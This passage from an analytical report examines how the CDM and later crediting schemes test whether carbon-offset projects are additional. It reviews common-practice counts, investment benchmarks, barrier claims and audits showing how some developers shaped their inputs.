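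The choice of comparable plants matters just as much. If 10 of the 40 wind farms of the right size are similar, F is 0.25. If the developer compares the same 10 with all 100 power stations of that size, F is 0.10. The UNFCCC's list of questions about its tools includes six on common practice, dated from 2011 to 2023. One from 2023 is about whether to separate power plants by energy source, and another, UNFCCC's *Interpretation of ‘Nall’ in Step 3 of CDM Tool 24* (2023), is about the meaning of N_all. A developer can also compare plants within a province instead of the whole country if it can justify an essential distinction between the two, and a province may have only three similar plants.

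Leaving out CDM projects makes sense in principle, because plants that exist only thanks to credits are not evidence of what companies build without credits. But it works badly if the Board has registered projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose seven of the ten similar plants in the example had joined the CDM, although their owners would have built them regardless. The developer would then count 33 comparable plants, 30 of them different, and F would be 0.09, so the seven mistaken approvals would make it easier for the next project to pass the test.

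The 20% limit is also somewhat arbitrary. UNFCCC's *Consistent use of market penetration metrics for additionality, common practice and FOIK* found that the limits in individual CDM methods ranged from 20% of the market for bus and rail systems to more than 50% for refrigeration. It compared these limits with Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, which implies that a technology faces significant market barriers until it reaches about 16% of its market. Even a well-chosen limit can give the wrong answer for a particular project, because it describes the typical one. Developers tend to build on the windiest sites first, so a country may have many profitable wind farms and still have sites where a farm would need credits.

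The successor scheme keeps the count but adds an alternative. The draft of UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis* introduced a second approach that measures a technology's share of a defined target market. The finished tool took effect on 10 October 2025. In December 2025, Gold Standard adopted a tool that varies the limit with the technology's maturity.

Under the CDM, a low F does not make a project additional. A technology may be rare because it is unprofitable, or because it has only just become cheap and companies may be about to build much more of it. Step 4 can therefore reject a project that passed the investment or barrier analysis, but it cannot make a failed project additional.

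### First of its kind

Under TOOL23, UNFCCC's *Additionality of first-of-its-kind project activities* (2015), a project can qualify as additional solely by being the first in the country to use its technology to supply a given output. The comparison includes only plants that were operating before the project started or published its file, whichever came earlier. The developer must also accept credits for at most ten years with no renewal, whereas other projects can choose a seven-year period and renew it twice. The shorter period limits how long the project can keep earning credits if the technology soon becomes common.

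The rule assumes that if nobody has used a technology, something must be stopping them. That is often true, but every technology that spreads without help also has a first user. The rule is easier to meet because plants of a different size class count as a different technology. The first large solar plant in a country can qualify even if the country already has many small ones.

Some CDM methods extend this treatment beyond the first project. Renewable power qualifies automatically if the technology has no more than 2% of the national grid's capacity, and efficient cookstoves qualify at up to 5% of the market, according to UNFCCC's *Ensuring the consistency in definitions of market penetration metrics and thresholds*. In that February 2022 note, the Methodologies Panel proposed a similar option for TOOL23, covering any technology with no more than 2.5% of its target market. Under the 2015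 version of TOOL23, which was still in force in February 2026, the second project to use a technology must go through the investment or barrier analysis.

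## What audits of project files found about stated returns

Project files are public, so outsiders can check how developers used the investment test, and several researchers have done so with samples of registered projects. Readers can see where each benchmark came from and whether they could redo the calculation. Comparing many files can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in one.

### The samples

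In *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, Schneider (2007) examined 93 projects chosen at random from the more than 800 then registered. Thirty-one of the 93 used the investment test. Schneider wrote the report at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, for the environmental group WWF.

In *Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* (2007), Michaelowa and Purohit covered 52 Indian projects registered by 20 May 2006 and read 19 of them in detail. Of the 52, nearly all claimed barriers, but only a third had an investment analysis.

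Cames and colleagues had many more projects to choose from, 7,418 by January 2014. They drew a sample of 300 that was representative by host country, technology, size and date, then picked 30 of those that used the investment test. One of the 30 had qualified by another route, so their disclosure figures cover 29 projects. To study benchmarks and returns, they used a much larger database that the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies, a Japanese research institute, had compiled from project files. The Öko-Institut also led this study, and Schneider reviewed it, so the two audits are not fully independent.

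### What developers disclosed

Three of the 31 project files in Schneider's sample gave only the result of the investment analysis, without supporting figures, and another five gave only the project's cost and the result. In all, nine calculations could not be reproduced from the files, although the rules already required developers to be transparent. Fourteen files gave detailed data on costs and revenues. Eleven of the 31 validation reports contained no clear statement that the validator had checked the figures, and most of those 11 simply repeated what the developer had written.

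Michaelowa and Purohit compared two Indian projects, one by JSW Steel and one by the vehicle maker Bajaj Auto, and judged that both would clearly have gone ahead without credits. The Board rejected only Bajaj's, because the developer had praised how attractive the project was without the CDM. Michaelowa and Purohit concluded that a project at that time was more likely to pass if its developer could hide how attractive it was.

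Disclosure then improved. More than 80% of the 29 files that Cames and colleagues read gave detailed input data, and none gave only a result. In more than 80% of the validation reports, validators confirmed that they had checked some or all of the main assumptions, and many of the reports cited contracts or other documents. Both samples are small, but the rise from 14 of 31 files to at least 24 of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

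Some inputs in these files are hard to dispute, such as the turbine price in a signed supplier contract, which is probably what the developer paid. Others, such as the future price of biomass fuel or carbon credits, are forecasts, and a validator can confirm only that they fall within a reasonable range. The CDM did not require developers to declare that their figures were true, although two other crediting schemes, the Verified Carbon Standard and the Climate Action Reserve, did.

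### Where developers got their benchmarks

The return developers said they needed ranged from 4% to 22% in Schneider's sample, and it sometimes differed between projects of the same type in the same country. Of the developers who compared their project with a benchmark, 58% used a rate from their own company. The tool allowed that only if no other company could carry out the project.

In China, developers had less choice, because nearly all of them used rates published by the government. Cames and colleagues found that 99% of Chinese wind projects and almost all biomass projects used 8%, a rate from government rules of 2002 and 2003 for assessing retrofits in the power industry. Among hydropower projects, 71% used 10%, from a 1995 code for small dams, and the rest used 8%. Projects that recover waste gas or heat mostly used 12% or more, and 16% of them used 18%, the internal cost of capital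 of a single cement company.

A published rate, such as the Chinese government's 8%, stops developers from choosing a high benchmark, but investors may not have used it. If Chinese investors were happy with 6%, a hypothetical wind farm returning 6.5% would pass the test even though they would have built it anyway. If they wanted 10%, a farm returning 9% would fail although it needed help. Cames and colleagues could not tell which was closer to the truth because they knew of no separate data on the returns Chinese investors required. The farm returning 6.5% would fail the test under the 6.3% benchmark that follows from the UNFCCC's default for China. The two rates come from different years, so the gap does not prove that 8% was too high.

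Developers had a reasonable argument for higher benchmarks. When the Board was preparing a standard formula for the cost of capital, they objected that a single rate for each country ignores differences in risk between industries. They also pointed out that the sensitivity analysis considers only favourable outcomes. If investors want 12%, and a project would return 15% if all goes well but lose money otherwise, the test counts the 15% against the project and ignores the possible loss. They argued that the benchmark has to be higher if the test is to reflect risk at all.

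The developers had weaker evidence that the proposed rates were too low. The formula gave a benchmark of about 11% for India, and they noted that gold had returned 14.8% a year over the previous ten years. But one good decade for gold does not show what investors in a power plant expected to earn. The developers' own figures included returns of 8.3% on Indian government bonds and 7.3% on bank deposits, which make 11% look less unreasonable. They also argued that a single national rate would be too high for electricity companies, whose shares are usually less risky than average. A rate that was too high would have made the test easier to pass for wind and hydropower, which came to account for 59% of registered projects.

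### Why so many returns fall just above 8%

Nearly all Chinese wind projects used the same benchmark, so their stated returns can be compared directly. Most developers put the return at 6% to 7% without credits and at 8% to 10% with them. Many stated a return with credits just over 8%, but very few stated one just under it. Developers did not need to reach 8% with credits to pass, as the Board had made clear in 2005.

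There may be an innocent explanation. A developer whose farm would return only 7.5% with credits may well decide not to build it, so it never applies to the CDM and the farm never appears in the data. That would leave a gap below 8% and, if poor sites are more common than good ones, many farms just above 8%. This explains the pattern only if investors treated 8% as a strict minimum, and nobody knows whether they did.

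Developers may instead have adjusted their inputs until the return with credits passed 8%. The credit price was an easy input to adjust, because market prices rose until mid-2008 and then fell sharply, and forecasts varied widely.

### The credit prices behind those returns

Cames and colleagues recalculated the return of every Chinese wind project at a credit price of €10, the median across all registered projects. At that price, many fell short of the 8% benchmark. In about 70 cases, the developer had estimated a return of only 4% to 6% without credits and had assumed a credit price of up to €17 to reach the benchmark. Cames and colleagues describe these as about 1% of China's wind projects, but 70 is about 1% of all registered CDM projects and closer to 6% of the Chinese wind farms in their data.

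Suppose the invented wind farm earns 110,000 credits a year, and its site is less windy than first assumed, so that it returns 5.5% without credits. At €10 each, the credits are worth €1.1 million a year and raise the return to about 7.0%, well below the benchmark. At €17 each, they raise it to 8.1%.

Hydropower projects in Vietnam had a similar pattern, with benchmarks of around 13%. More than half would have missed their benchmark at €10 a credit. The developers of those projects assumed a median price of €15.50 and a maximum of €30, while the median for the other Vietnamese hydropower projects was €10. Some Indian wind projects also depended on higher prices, with a median of €14.

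Developers as a whole do not seem to have exaggerated. Up to 2010, the typical credit price in project files followed the market. When the market price then fell, developers kept their old assumptions, but professional analysts were also predicting a recovery. Only a minority of developers look suspicious, because they assumed much higher prices than others did at the time. Even those prices may have a partly innocent explanation, since a developer with a good contract for its credits could afford to build on a poorer site, but checking this would require the contracts. Cames and colleagues say that the Vietnamese figures are not definitive evidence of gaming.

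Because the test leaves out credit income, the pattern is evidence of how developers behaved, not of how many projects passed wrongly. It suggests that some developers chose inputs to fit the story they wanted to tell, even where no rule required it. Developers who did that with credit prices may have done the same with inputs that did decide the result, such as running costs or the amount of wind. Schneider cites two reports of this kind. According to one, Indian wind developers systematically left out tax benefits, which made their returns look much lower. According to the other, the figures in some dams' project files differed from those in official endorsement reports.

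### Changing one input at a time

In 2007, developers did not do the sensitivity analysis very consistently. In Schneider's sample, they changed between one and seven inputs, by 2% to 50%, and one developer who should have done the analysis left it out. Later guidance made 10% the normal variation.

None of the developers in Cames and colleagues' sample changed more than one input at a time, and the rules did not require them to. Nearly all of them also argued that even a 10% change in a single input was implausible.

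In the invented wind farm, where the return is 6.5% and the benchmark is 8%, small errors in two inputs are enough to change the result:

| Change | Return without credits |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Revenue 5% higher | 7.3% |
| Construction cost 5% lower | 7.2% |
| Both | Just over 8% |

A developer could persuade a validator that neither change matters, since each alone leaves the farm's return at least 0.7 percentage points below the benchmark. But the two changes together make the farm attractive without credits. This matters most if the developer has skewed several inputs slightly in the same direction, because each input may look reasonable next to those of similar projects.

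Changing every input in the project's favour at once would be too strict, though, because honest errors often cancel out. It would be fairer to estimate how likely each combination of inputs is and calculate how often the return reaches the benchmark, but the validator would still depend on the developer for many of those estimates.

### The signal-to-noise problem

For some projects, even an honest developer's stated return cannot show whether credits made the difference, because credits change the return by less than the normal uncertainty in it. Cames and colleagues call this a problem of signal and noise. The signal is the amount that credits add to the return, and the noise is the uncertainty about everything else, such as construction costs, fuel prices and wind.

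They compared project types using the returns that developers stated in their files. The figures below are averages from a database kept by UNEP DTU, a research partnership between the UN Environment Programme and the Technical University of Denmark.

| Project type | Number of projects | Without credits | With credits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine methane | 70 | 2.1% | 29.5% | 27.5 |
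| Methane avoidance, such as treating manure | 203 | 3.8% | 21.1% | 17.3 |
| Landfill gas | 183 | 2.5% | 18.0% | 15.6 |
| Biomass power | 271 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.1 |
| Hydropower | 1,753 | 7.7% | 11.0% | 3.3 |
| Wind | 2,162 | 7.1% | 9.7% | 2.6 |
| Solar | 154 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1.4 |

Credits turn the typical coal mine project from a very poor investment into an excellent one, and no plausible error in its other inputs would do the same. For an average wind farm, credits add 2.6 percentage points to the return, about as much as a 17% rise in electricity revenue would if its running costs are like those of the invented farm. A 20-year revenue forecast could quite possibly be wrong by that much. Schneider describes a 125-megawatt wind project in Karnataka, India, that passed although credits raised its return only from 7.36% to 7.87%, less than a sixth of the way to the 10.75% the developer said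 it needed.

Fuel prices add further noise to the returns of projects that save energy. At 2010 prices in industrialised countries, a factory that cut its emissions by one tonne by burning less natural gas saved about $150 on gas. The saving was more than $250 with light fuel oil and $37 with coal. A credit worth $10 or $20 is small compared with the savings on gas or oil, and changes in fuel prices often alter those savings by more than the credit is worth.

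The table relies on the developers' own figures. Developers had a reason to state a low return without credits and, as the Chinese wind data suggest, a high enough return with them. If they exaggerated, the true gains are smaller than the table shows. The table also reflects credit prices from before the market collapsed, after which credits added much less to returns.

Credits may have had an effect even though the signal is weak. If many wind farms are close to being profitable, an extra 2.6 points could lead companies to build a good number of them, even if nobody could say which ones. Cames and colleagues accept that a gain of 3.5 points might sometimes be decisive. They also cite a 2014 study by Liu, which found that the CDM had more than twice as much effect on the spread of wind power in China as technology costs and industrial policy did. The signal-to-noise argument shows that a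 validator cannot reliably pick out the additional wind farms by their returns, but it leaves open how many there are.

### The overall verdict of the 2016 study

Cames and colleagues graded twelve project types, which covered 76% of registered projects and 85% of the credits that projects could earn between 2013 and 2020. The grade is the likelihood that a project is additional and does not receive more credits than it should.

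| Likelihood of sound credits | Project types | Share of projects graded | Share of their potential credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wind, hydropower, waste heat, switching fossil fuels, cookstoves, most efficient lighting | 85% | 73% |
| Medium | Biomass, landfill gas, coal mine methane, adipic acid, HFC-23 under the older rules | 13% | 20% |
| High | Nitric acid, HFC-23 under the newer rules | 2% | 7% |

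A small number of projects that earn credits from waste gases, such as the nitrous oxide from factories that make adipic and nitric acid, account for all the "high" grades. Landfill and coal mine projects are likely to be additional but received only a medium grade because they may earn too many credits for the methane they capture. Wind was graded low because credits add little to its return, many governments subsidise it, its costs had fallen, and it was already widespread in China and India.

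Cames and colleagues gave each project type a single grade instead of judging projects one by one, so every wind farm counts as low, even one in a poor country where no subsidy exists. The 85% therefore does not mean that 85% of CDM projects would have gone ahead anyway. It also covers only the projects they graded, and the low group is 65% of all registered projects.

The result depends mostly on the grades for wind and hydropower, which account for 4,372 of the 4,826 projects in the low group. If they had received a medium grade instead, the low share would have fallen from 85% to 8% of projects and from 73% to about 10% of credits. The low grade for wind farms was a judgment based on the small gain from credits, the subsidies and the falling costs, rather than the result of a formula. According to the study, such assessments can give only "rough and directional estimates".

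Schneider's earlier estimate relied on similar judgement. Schneider sorted project types into three groups by how much credits at €10 raised their returns, and concluded that additionality was unlikely or questionable for about 40% of projects and 20% of credits. The share is higher in the 2016 study mainly because the mix of projects changed. Projects with no income besides credits supplied about two thirds of credits in 2007, but less than a quarter of the potential credits for 2013 to 2020. Most of the later projects were power plants, for which the test works least well, and the tighter rules and fuller files did not make up for that.

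### What the successor scheme changed

Cames and colleagues recommended dropping the investment test for project types with a weak signal and tightening it for the rest. The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism kept the test for all types but adopted several stricter rules. In 2026 the UNFCCC drafted a second version of the mechanism's investment tool, A6.4-AMT-002.

Under the draft, a developer can no longer choose the higher of two benchmarks. If other companies could also carry out the project, the developer must use the more conservative of its own rate and the market's, and show that it used a consistent rate for similar investments in the past. These rules deal with much of what Schneider found in 2007, but they may not prevent a repeat of China's 8%. The UNFCCC's expert panel wrote in the notes to an earlier draft that a host country can still propose its own benchmark as part of a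 "standardized baseline", a set of figures that applies to a whole sector.

Stricter rules also apply to inputs that are uncertain by more than 5%. The developer must either choose a cautious value for them or include them in the sensitivity analysis. A developer who prepares its file before the project starts must later update the analysis with the figures that applied on the start date, because early cost estimates may turn out to be wrong. However, the expert panel dropped a proposed rule that validators must read three years of a company's accounts when the company uses its own benchmark, because it considered this too burdensome.

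The draft does not explicitly require developers to vary several inputs together, although it asks them to look for scenarios in which the project would reach its benchmark. It also sets no minimum for the effect of credits. The Supervisory Body had earlier passed over two options that would have required a numerical test of that effect. A developer could therefore still support its case with an optimistic credit price, unless the validator objects.

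The rule that helps most with weak signals rejects a project if any required variation brings its return up to the benchmark. For the invented wind farm, 10% more revenue adds 1.6 points to the return, while credits add 2.6 points to the average wind farm in the CDM files. To pass, a farm like the invented one must therefore have a return more than 1.6 points below the benchmark, and credits of that size could lift it to the benchmark only if the gap is no more than 2.6 points. For coal mine methane, the range between these two limits is more than 20 points wide. For solar, where credits added only 1.4 points, there would be no such range if returns are as sensitive to revenue as they are for wind.

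## What audits of project files found about barriers and common practice

Most early developers relied on barriers rather than rates of return. Schneider sampled 93 projects in 2007 for Öko-Institut's *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* and found that 74% used the barrier analysis. A barrier claim is harder to audit than a stated return because there is no calculation to redo. A reader can only look for evidence that the obstacle existed, that it would have stopped the project, and that credits removed it.

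### What developers named as barriers

Many developers named risks that nearly every investment faces in any country, such as a change in the exchange rate, a cut in the price the government pays for renewable power, or a change in the price of biomass. Others named ordinary features of their technology, such as the risks of storing rice husks, which plants elsewhere had long known how to manage. Some blamed their own managers' unwillingness to invest. One developer's main barrier was that "the project would not occur without CERs", which the analysis was supposed to show.

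Most of these risks were probably real. But wind farms face exchange-rate risk whether or not they need credits, so citing that risk does not help a validator tell which ones do. Of the developers who used the barrier analysis, 43% did not explain why their barrier would have stopped the project, and the same share gave no evidence that their main barriers existed. Developers did not explain how the CDM would help in 71% of small projects and 39% of large ones.

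Large projects were not allowed to count cost as a barrier, but 61% did, and their validators accepted it. Some small projects listed their costs but not their revenues, so nobody could tell whether they were profitable.

Michaelowa and Purohit's *Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* found much the same. Developers mentioned technological barriers most often, and only a third of projects used independent data. Michaelowa and Purohit read 19 files in detail and thought five contained arguments so doubtful that the validators should have rejected them.

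Validators seldom showed how they had checked the claims. In Schneider's sample, 6% of the validation reports had nothing on the barrier analysis and another 32% mostly repeated the developer's text. Only 6% assessed every barrier in detail. Validators may have seen documents that they did not mention in their reports, but outsiders cannot tell. Schneider (2009), a journal article based on the same 93 projects, calls the barrier analysis "highly subjective" and difficult to validate.

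Even a well-documented barrier may not show that a project reduces emissions. Schneider gives the example of a power company with a poor credit rating that can finance a new gas-fired plant only with the help of CDM credits. If gas plants are generally profitable in that country, another company might have built one on the same site or nearby. The credits would then remove a real barrier without lowering emissions. In another example, a consultant looking for possible CDM projects finds a profitable energy saving that a company had overlooked. The saving faces no barrier, but nobody would have noticed it without the CDM. A strict barrier test would approve the gas plant and reject the energy saving.

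### Why developers stopped relying on barriers

Cames and colleagues found that about 24% of projects registered before 2010 used the barrier analysis without an investment analysis, compared with 1–2% of those registered from 2010 on. Developers still mentioned barriers in the later projects, but mostly to support a case based on the rate of return.

These percentages include a large correction. In the database that Cames and colleagues used, 38% of projects had no investment analysis before 2010, 10% in 2010 and 2011, and 14% later. They read 30 of these files and found that many developers had done an investment analysis but called it a barrier, as the rules for small projects allowed. This was true of 36% of the earlier files, which lowers 38% to 24%, and of 90% of the later ones, which lowers 10% and 14% to 1% and 1.4%. Thirty files is a small sample for such a big adjustment, but even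 if only two thirds of the later files had contained an investment analysis, the share without one would still have fallen to below 5%.

Cames and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. One is the Board's October 2009 rule on obstacles that money can remove, which fits the timing. The other is that validators may have become stricter as the Board improved how it accredited them. The Board's 2008 guidance on the investment analysis may also have contributed by making that test easier to use. The doubtful projects may have remained, because a developer who could no longer rely on the exchange rate could move to the investment test and choose a cautious forecast of revenue.

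### The advice to drop the barrier step

Cames and colleagues recommended deleting the barrier analysis, since hardly anyone still used it alone, and moving the rules on pricing barriers into the investment step. They also accepted that non-financial barriers can stop profitable projects. This is in tension with their recommendation, which would leave a profitable project no way to pass if it faced a genuine obstacle that nobody could price.

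Their solution is to rely on the common-practice analysis for evidence of barriers. If modern boilers are profitable and sugar mills still do not buy them, something must be stopping the mills, and the low market share is better evidence of that barrier than a developer's description. This is reasonable, but it relies on market share more than the CDM does, since a low share cannot make a project additional under CDM rules. A developer could also lower the share by choosing a favorable comparison group.

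The CDM's successor did not follow the advice. According to a 2025 cover note from the UNFCCC, developers can still use either an investment analysis or a barrier analysis, and must add a common-practice analysis.

### How developers chose their comparison groups

Before the common-practice test had a numerical limit, developers often defined the project's technology narrowly and the comparison group broadly. A developer might describe its plant as biomass cogeneration with high-pressure boilers and compare it with all the power stations in the country, a standard by which almost any plant is rare. Validators did little to prevent this. In Schneider's sample, validators of projects that used the test did not mention it in 32% of their reports, mainly repeated the developer's text in 24%, and assessed it in detail in 10%.

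For the 2016 study, Cames and colleagues read the common-practice analyses of 30 projects, 12 of them registered after 2011, when the numerical test was in place. Twenty of the projects were in China and 17 were wind farms, so the results describe Chinese power projects better than landfills or cookstoves. The newer files were more detailed and better organised, but 24 of the 30 developers still compared their project with plants in an area smaller than the host country, usually a province or state. These included all 20 developers in China and all three in India, but only one of the seven in other countries.

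Most of them argued that electricity tariffs, natural resources and labour costs differ from province to province. This is plausible in countries as large as China and India, but China has had a national tariff for wind power since 2009, with four rates between 0.51 and 0.61 yuan per kilowatt-hour that depend on how windy the region is. India's tariffs also vary with the wind, so two farms in the same state can receive different rates. Cames and colleagues conclude that the different rates reflect local wind under a broadly national system of support, and do not make each province a separate market. Higher rates in less windy places should, if anything, make returns more similar. Their argument is weaker for Chinese farms planned before 2009.

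Only three of the 30 developers found any similar project outside the CDM. Nine argued that since every comparable plant was in the CDM or waiting to join, their own could not be viable without it. Most developers supported their claims with public documents such as energy statistics, but these had no information on local tariffs, resources or labour costs. In 21 cases the validator consulted documents such as energy statistics or the World Bank's website. In the other nine, the validator only repeated the developer's claim in its report. No validator assessed the claims about local investment conditions, on which the choice of province depended.

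### The 40-plant example again

In the invented country with 40 comparable plants, ten use the project's technology, so F is 0.25 and the project is common practice.

Suppose the developer persuades its validator that only its own province is relevant. The province has ten plants, seven of which use a different technology, so F = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The project's technology is more common there than in the country as a whole, but the project passes because only three plants are similar and the rule requires more than three for common practice. A developer in a large country can therefore use a protection meant for small countries by choosing a small area. If the other seven similar plants are in three more provinces, with two or three in each, a new project in any of the four provinces can also pass.

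Using the whole country makes no difference if most of the plants with the technology are CDM projects. If eight of the ten are, the developer leaves them out and counts 32 plants instead of 40. F falls to about 0.06 and the project passes again, even though a quarter of the country's plants use the technology.

### Whether to count credited projects

Cames and colleagues point out that if every new wind farm in a country joins the CDM, wind power can never count as common practice, even if it has more than half the market and earns excellent returns. The nine developers who cited full participation as evidence for their own projects assumed that companies join because they need the credits. But a company whose wind farm is already profitable would also join, as long as the credits were worth more than the cost of applying. One would therefore expect full participation whether or not the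 farms are additional.

Counting every credited plant would cause the opposite mistake. If credits were the reason for a country's first ten wind farms, an eleventh that needed them just as much could fail the common-practice test because credits had made wind farms common. Cames and colleagues would generally count CDM projects, but let the method for a particular technology phase them in. They cite a proposal by the campaign group International Rivers to count each project after three years of full operation. Any such date is a compromise, but it would stop an industry from staying exempt indefinitely. The CDM's first-of-its-kind rule does not exclude credited plants.

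### One limit for every industry

Cames and colleagues also object to using the same 20% limit in every industry. In an industry with only two technologies, both can easily exceed 20%. In electricity, where a country may use coal, gas, hydropower, wind, biomass and solar, an ordinary technology may never reach it. Hydropower might supply only 5% of a country's electricity because companies have already dammed nearly all the suitable rivers, yet one more dam would not be unusual. The minimum number of similar plants is also a problem. If a country has four plants and three use the same technology, a fifth plant using it does not count as common practice, although the technology has 75% of the market.

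The size range, half to one and a half times the project's capacity, suits some technologies badly. For a wind farm of 20 one-megawatt turbines, the developer counts farms of 10 to 30 megawatts and ignores one with eight identical turbines. The rule that a 20% difference in unit cost makes a technology different can have the opposite of its intended effect. A proposed plant that produces electricity much more cheaply than existing plants counts as different, although it is the one a company would be most likely to build without credits. Two of the sampled hydropower projects relied on a cost difference.

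A count of all existing plants also lags behind the market, since power stations last for decades. Suppose wind farms supply 1% of a country's electricity but make up 40% of the capacity built in the last three years. Wind would look rare in a count of all plants, even though it is one of the main technologies investors now choose. Its share of recent construction is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

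A presentation that the UNFCCC prepared for the CDM's Board in March 2022 has figures for an unnamed country where electric cars were 1% of new passenger cars in 2019, 8% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The average is 8.3%, which is about half the latest year's share but above the 5% limit that the Board's technical panel was proposing for sales. If cars last 15 years and total sales are steady, the electric cars sold in those three years would make up about 1.7% of the cars on the road, below the 2.5% limit the panel was proposing for stock. The country's electric cars would therefore qualify as a rare technology when measured by stock but not by sales.

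Cames and colleagues recommended applying both measures in industries with long-lived equipment and treating a technology as common practice if it exceeds the limit on either. They also recommended setting a separate limit for each technology and barring developers from using any area smaller than the country.

### Why the count is still more objective in principle

Despite these faults, Cames and colleagues considered the common-practice test more objective than the investment and barrier tests, and recommended using market shares more widely. The investment test depends on what a developer expected to earn, and the barrier test on what stood in its way. The developer knows far more about both than the validator does. The common-practice test uses facts such as the number of wind farms in a country, which do not depend on anyone's motives, and much of this information is available from outside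 the company.

The audit supports this view. Cames and colleagues could challenge the developers' choice of a province by reading China's and India's tariff rules, without seeing any company's accounts. They had no such outside evidence to test China's 8% benchmark. Developers have discretion over a count mostly through how they define its terms, and anyone can read those definitions and replace them with better ones. But this helps only if the validator or regulator does so before approving the project.

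The CDM did not make these fixes. According to the German website Carbon Mechanisms, the Board reconsidered the common-practice and first-of-its-kind tools at its 96th meeting and kept both unchanged, although some members strongly criticised the first-of-its-kind approach. In March 2022 the technical panel was still revising the common-practice tool, and the 2015 version remained current.

### Repairs in the successor's tool

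The successor scheme's *Common practice analysis* (A6.4-AMT-001) offers two approaches. Approach A is for large, separate plants such as power stations. The developer lists comparable plants, identifies the similar ones and calculates their share, as under the CDM, by number or by capacity. Approach B is for small devices that many households or firms might buy, such as cookstoves. The developer divides the number in use, or recent sales, by the size of the market the product could realistically reach.

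The main change is that the UNFCCC has moved most of the choices from individual developers to the approved method for each type of project. The method sets the approach, the area, the size range, the meaning of "similar", the limit, and whether to count the existing stock or recent additions. The tool's suggested limits are about 3% for stock and 10% for recent additions. The maximum is 16% for stock and 20% for recent additions, rising to 20% and 25% in the least developed countries and small island states.

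The tool also lets developers exclude fewer credited projects. They may exclude a project of any age if credits are its only income, but may exclude other credited projects only if those projects were registered under the new scheme in the previous five years. Data must be no more than three years old, and developers must widen the area if it has fewer than three comparable plants. A project now passes on the number of similar plants alone only if there are fewer than two. Previously, it passed if there were three or fewer.

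The table applies both sets of rules to the 40-plant example. It counts existing plants in a country that is neither a least developed country nor a small island state.

| Comparison group | Similar plants | F | CDM | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, all plants | 10 of 40 | 0.25 | Common practice | Common practice |
| One province | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | Passes | Common practice |
| Whole country, without eight credited plants | 2 of 32 | 0.06 | Passes | Common practice at a 3% limit, passes at 16% |

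The successor's result in the last row assumes that the eight plants joined within the past five years. If they joined earlier, the developer has to count them and the project fails, as in the first row. The new rules therefore close the provincial loophole in this example and partly close the one for credited plants. A fast-spreading technology can still avoid being counted as common practice if most of its plants are recent and have joined the scheme, which is when a count is most needed.

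Other gaps depend on how carefully people write and approve the methods. A method can still allow an area smaller than the country. It can treat plants as different because of their cost or the subsidies available when their owners decided to build. It can also replace the tool's approach with its own. A company that plans to use a method may write it, although the Supervisory Body must approve it. In July 2026, the UNFCCC published a draft second version of the tool that extends it to programmes of many small projects but keeps the limits and the five-year rule.

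### The Gold Standard tool

Gold Standard's December 2025 tool always uses the share of the market that already has the technology. Its rules on what makes two plants different are stricter than those of the CDM's successor. Each method must include a table of technical characteristics, and an existing plant with all the required ones counts as similar. Size, cost, subsidies and market conditions cannot make a plant different, which rules out several of the arguments in the CDM files. Plants are compared across the host country unless the method's author can show that local conditions are clearly separate, for example because a region has an isolated electricity grid.

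The limit depends on how established the technology is:

| Stage of adoption | Existing stock | Recent additions or sales |
|---|---|---|
| New, with little market presence | 2.5% | 5% |
| Proven, but still facing significant barriers | 10% | 15% |
| Growing rapidly | 16% | 25% |

Limits are higher in the least developed countries and small island states, and for projects aimed at poor households in any country. If the method's author has no reliable recent data on the technology's stage, the strictest limit applies, so missing data no longer helps the project.

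Gold Standard, however, treats credited plants more leniently than the successor scheme does. A developer must exclude from the count of similar plants any that registered with the CDM, Gold Standard, the successor scheme or a comparable voluntary programme, no matter how long ago, but still includes them in the total market. In the 40-plant example, F is therefore 2/40, or 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.06 under the CDM's rule, and the project passes unless the technology counts as new. An industry in which every plant earns credits would have an F of zero indefinitely.

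The old problem of a narrow technology in a broad market also remains. In Gold Standard's example table of characteristics, a plant counts as similar only if it uses gasification and runs on rice husks. Suppose a country has 200 power plants of roughly equal size, of which 40 burn biomass and four gasify rice husks, none with credits. If "similar" means biomass, F is 20%, which exceeds every stock limit in the table. If it means rice-husk gasification, F is 2%, and the project passes all of them. The successor's tool at least includes an instruction to the method's author to set a lower limit for a narrower definition.

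The definition matters even more for small projects under Gold Standard's rules. A small project that uses a technology Gold Standard's method classes as new counts as additional without an investment or barrier analysis. A definition that was too narrow only removed a safeguard under the CDM, but here it could be enough to get a project approved.

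## What insiders said

A project file contains only what a developer chose to send the regulator. People in the industry also knew what developers told their banks, and sometimes whether a company had meant to build even without credits. Some of them discussed this with a doctoral researcher, the organisers of an expert survey and American diplomats in India.

### Haya's interviews

Barbara Haya interviewed people in the carbon market between 2006 and 2008 for a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign groups International Rivers and Friends of the Earth summarised the answers in a 2008 fact sheet, *Trading in Fake Carbon Credits*. Many developers admitted that they would have built their projects without credits, and many validators, consultants and credit traders thought that most CDM projects were not additional. The developers' admissions count against both the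 investment and the barrier claims in the project files, since a company that would have built anyway did not face a prohibitive barrier or find the return too low.

The developers had little to gain from telling Haya this, and might have lost their credits if the Executive Board had heard it, so the admissions are believable. But the campaign groups wanted governments to end the CDM after 2012, and Haya was International Rivers' contact for the fact sheet. The fact sheet omits the number of interviewees and how Haya chose them, so "numerous" could mean ten developers or a hundred.

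The groups also reported that 76% of the projects the Board had registered by 1 October 2008 were already running when they were registered. They argued that most developers who needed the credits would have waited for approval before building.

At a discount rate of 8%, the invented wind farm is worth 10.7 million less than it costs, and credits of 1.1 million a year are worth 10.8 million today. The credits barely cover the shortfall, so building early makes sense only if approval is almost certain. If the credits brought in 2 million a year, they would be worth 19.6 million, and building early would make sense at any chance of approval above about 55%. An early start therefore suggests that a project with small credits did not need them, but it is weak evidence about a project with large ones.

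Haya later published a study of India's electricity sector. According to Carbon Market Watch (2010), the study concluded that testing projects one at a time is "essentially subjective and inaccurate". Haya recommended finding another way to pick the projects that would change emissions, and keeping any credit scheme small compared with rich countries' own targets.

### The expert survey

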